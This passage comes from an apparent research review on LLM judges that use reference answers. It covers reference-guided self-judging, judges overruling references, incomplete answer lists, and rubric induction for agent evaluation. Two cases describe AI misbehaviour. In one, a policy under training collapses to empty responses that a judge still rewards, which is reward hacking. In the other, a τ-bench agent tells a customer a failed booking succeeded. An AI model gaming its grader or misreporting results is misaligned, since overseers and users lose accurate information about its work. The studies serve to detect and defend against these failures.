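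The effect of a reference also depends on the judge's instructions. On language-teaching tasks, *L2-Bench* (2026) found that judges with a reference agreed with human raters about as well as judges without one, or slightly better. When the prompt with the reference also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the judges agreed with human raters less than they did with no reference.

### Training against a judge that sees references

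*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) began by comparing prompts. Eleven open models judged which of two responses was better, and with the paper's own reference-free prompt their choices matched the human label 73.7% of the time. Two earlier prompts that supplied a reference but said little about how to use it reached 74.0% and 74.8%. A new prompt that told the judges to check facts against the reference and to discourage material that went beyond it reached 79.1%.

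GPT-4o wrote those references, so the weaker judges could draw on a stronger model's knowledge. When GPT-4o judged with its own references, its accuracy rose only from 86.8% to 87.6%. On a deliberately difficult set, it scored 85.4% without references, 86.8% with its own and 88.4% with human-corrected versions of them.

Shi and colleagues then trained two policies, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B. Each policy judged its own responses. DeepSeek-V3 wrote reference answers to 60,000 instructions for about $40, and each policy first learned to imitate these answers. It then wrote five responses to each instruction and, given the reference answer, judged which response in every pair was better. DPO trained it to prefer the response it had judged best to the one it had judged worst. A control run used the same procedure but did not show the judge the references.

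| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then self-judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then self-judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Letting the judge see the references added an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard. The smallest gain, 2.3 points for Qwen on Arena-Hard, could be due to chance. The final policies did about as well as policies trained with ArmoRM, a reward model that other researchers had built from preference data.

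A GPT-4-family model judges both benchmarks, so these gains lack an independent check. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Arena-Hard also gave very high scores to the policies that had stopped doing what users asked. Shi and colleagues' policies may have become more helpful, but they may also have moved closer to DeepSeek-V3's style, which both benchmarks reward. DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard.

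One comparison suggests that resemblance to the references explains part of the gain. Shi and colleagues replaced the judge with ROUGE, a measure that counts the words and phrases a response shares with the reference. This raised Llama's Arena-Hard score from 42.2 to 52.1, close to the 53.8 from self-judging without references. But on AlpacaEval, ROUGE reached only 56.4, compared with 67.5 for self-judging.

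The benefit of references also differs between the two benchmarks. Showing the judge references written by the weaker GPT-4o-mini raised Llama's AlpacaEval score by 1.8 points but its Arena-Hard score by 16.6. With DeepSeek-V3's references, the gains were 5.6 and 4.9. For both policies, references substantially improved scores on coding and mathematics, where a reference can often be used to check whether an answer is correct. Testing the trained policies on maths problems with an answer key would show whether that improvement is real.

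### When the judge overrules the reference

A correct reference doesn't help if the judge ignores it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct references in four sets of factual questions with wrong ones. They asked thirteen judges whether responses agreed with the reference provided. Each question had one response that matched the reference and one that didn't, so a judge that followed the reference would score 100% even if the reference was wrong. These are the results on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the wrong reference was a random answer of the same type.

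| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected every response would score 50%. Accuracy fell most on responses that matched the replacement reference, which the judges often rejected because it conflicted with their own answers. Accuracy hardly changed when the replacement agreed with the judges' own answers, so the errors came from the conflict rather than an inability to do the task. Larger models were not consistently better, and more detailed instructions, worked examples and requests for step-by-step reasoning brought only limited improvement.

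Judges followed plausible replacement references more readily than random ones, which are often absurd. GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ was 77.1% with plausible replacements. The judges' tendency to follow plausible references may also explain why Krumdick and colleagues found that judges graded far better with experts' references on questions the judges had answered incorrectly.

Overruling the reference could be useful if the answer key contains mistakes, but it is a problem when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date. If someone has broken a record since the judge was trained, the judge may reject a policy's correct answer even when the reference names the new holder. Training would then discourage the correct answer.

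### When the reference leaves out correct answers

References for factual questions are usually short lists of accepted answers, which can be incomplete or out of date. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared a reference-based judge with human annotators on 624 answers. The judge accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly because the references were incomplete.

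They repeated the comparison on 998 new answers. Annotators graded 400 of these by looking up the facts, without seeing the references. Some methods give partial credit, so the table shows average credit instead of error rates.

| Method | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Judge with references, accept or reject | 2.7% | 19.8% |
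| Judge with references, five-point scale | 7.1% | 16.1% |
| Judge with references and retrieved facts | 7.3% | 8.2% |

Incomplete references usually make a policy look worse than it is. If a policy is right 80% of the time, the accept-or-reject judge in the table would pass about 65% of its answers. In training, correct answers that aren't on the list would go unrewarded, and the policy might learn to avoid them.

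The last row shows Feng and colleagues' remedy, FactForm. A language model writes search queries from the question alone, retrieves passages from Wikipedia and condenses them into a short note, so the candidate answer can't influence this evidence, as in blind solving. The judge accepts an answer that matches a reference, unless it contains a serious factual error, and otherwise consults the note.

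Compared with the accept-or-reject judge, FactForm withholds less than half as much credit from correct answers but gives nearly three times as much to wrong ones. The two errors together are smaller, so FactForm is better for estimating a model's accuracy. It may be worse as a training reward, because a policy can exploit the credit given to wrong answers. Feng and colleagues tested FactForm only as a grader.

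### When a response contains no answer

A judge can have a correct and complete reference and still accept a response that contains no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was discovered when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received each question, its reference answer and the policy's response, and checked whether the response matched the reference. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and no longer contained any reasoning, but the judge kept rewarding them.

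Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges very short responses with no useful content. How often a judge accepted them varied by response. On one broad set of questions, the acceptance rate reached 80% for Llama-3-70B and 29% for GPT-4o, but at most about 4% for OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than medium-sized ones, and neither majority voting nor step-by-step reasoning was a reliable defence. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped considerably, perhaps because the judge could then do little except compare the response with the reference.

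Additional training also helped. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these as wrong. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on these and 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The judge accepted almost none of the empty responses and still agreed closely with human graders (Cohen's kappa of 0.90).

Developers can look for this weakness before training by giving the judge answers that should fail. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, tests three judges this way, giving them each case and its reference solution. Besides the essays, the judges grade the reference solution itself, the solution to a different case and a text that only repeats the facts of the case. High marks for either of the last two would show that a judge wasn't checking the answer against the reference.

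### Using known outcomes to write the rubric

An agent can often complete a task in many ways, so there may be no single reference to compare its work with. Developers may still have records of past runs and know which ones succeeded. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used such records to improve a judge's rubric with a method called RubricForge.

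The judge first grades a batch of past runs with a general rubric. A language model then reads the runs the judge got wrong, along with their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric. The method keeps the new rubric if it does at least as well as the best earlier one on a separate set of runs. After many rounds, the judge uses the best rubric, now fixed, to grade new runs without knowing their outcomes.

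Quinn and colleagues tested this on τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests and a program checks the final state of a database. In one run, the booking tool reported that the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The judge passed this run under the general rubric but failed it under the new one, which required evidence that the agent had met the request.

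| Judge's instructions | Failed runs accepted (of 52) | Successful runs accepted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| General rubric | 9 | 2 |
| General rubric plus four labelled examples | 17 | 3 |
| RubricForge | 6 | 2 |

The new rubric reduced the false positive rate by one third, from 0.173 to 0.115, though Quinn and colleagues describe the reduction as roughly half. The difference is only three runs and could be due to chance (p = 0.248). On WebShop, an online shopping benchmark, the number of failed runs the judge accepted fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

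With the new rubric, the judge also accepted only two of the ten successful τ-bench runs. Six of the eight runs it accepted were failures, and its discrimination was 0.085. A 7-billion-parameter model was both agent and judge, and a stronger judge might make better use of the same outcomes. The agent's weights stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't measure whether an agent trained against the new rubric would learn to write transcripts that satisfy it without completing the task.
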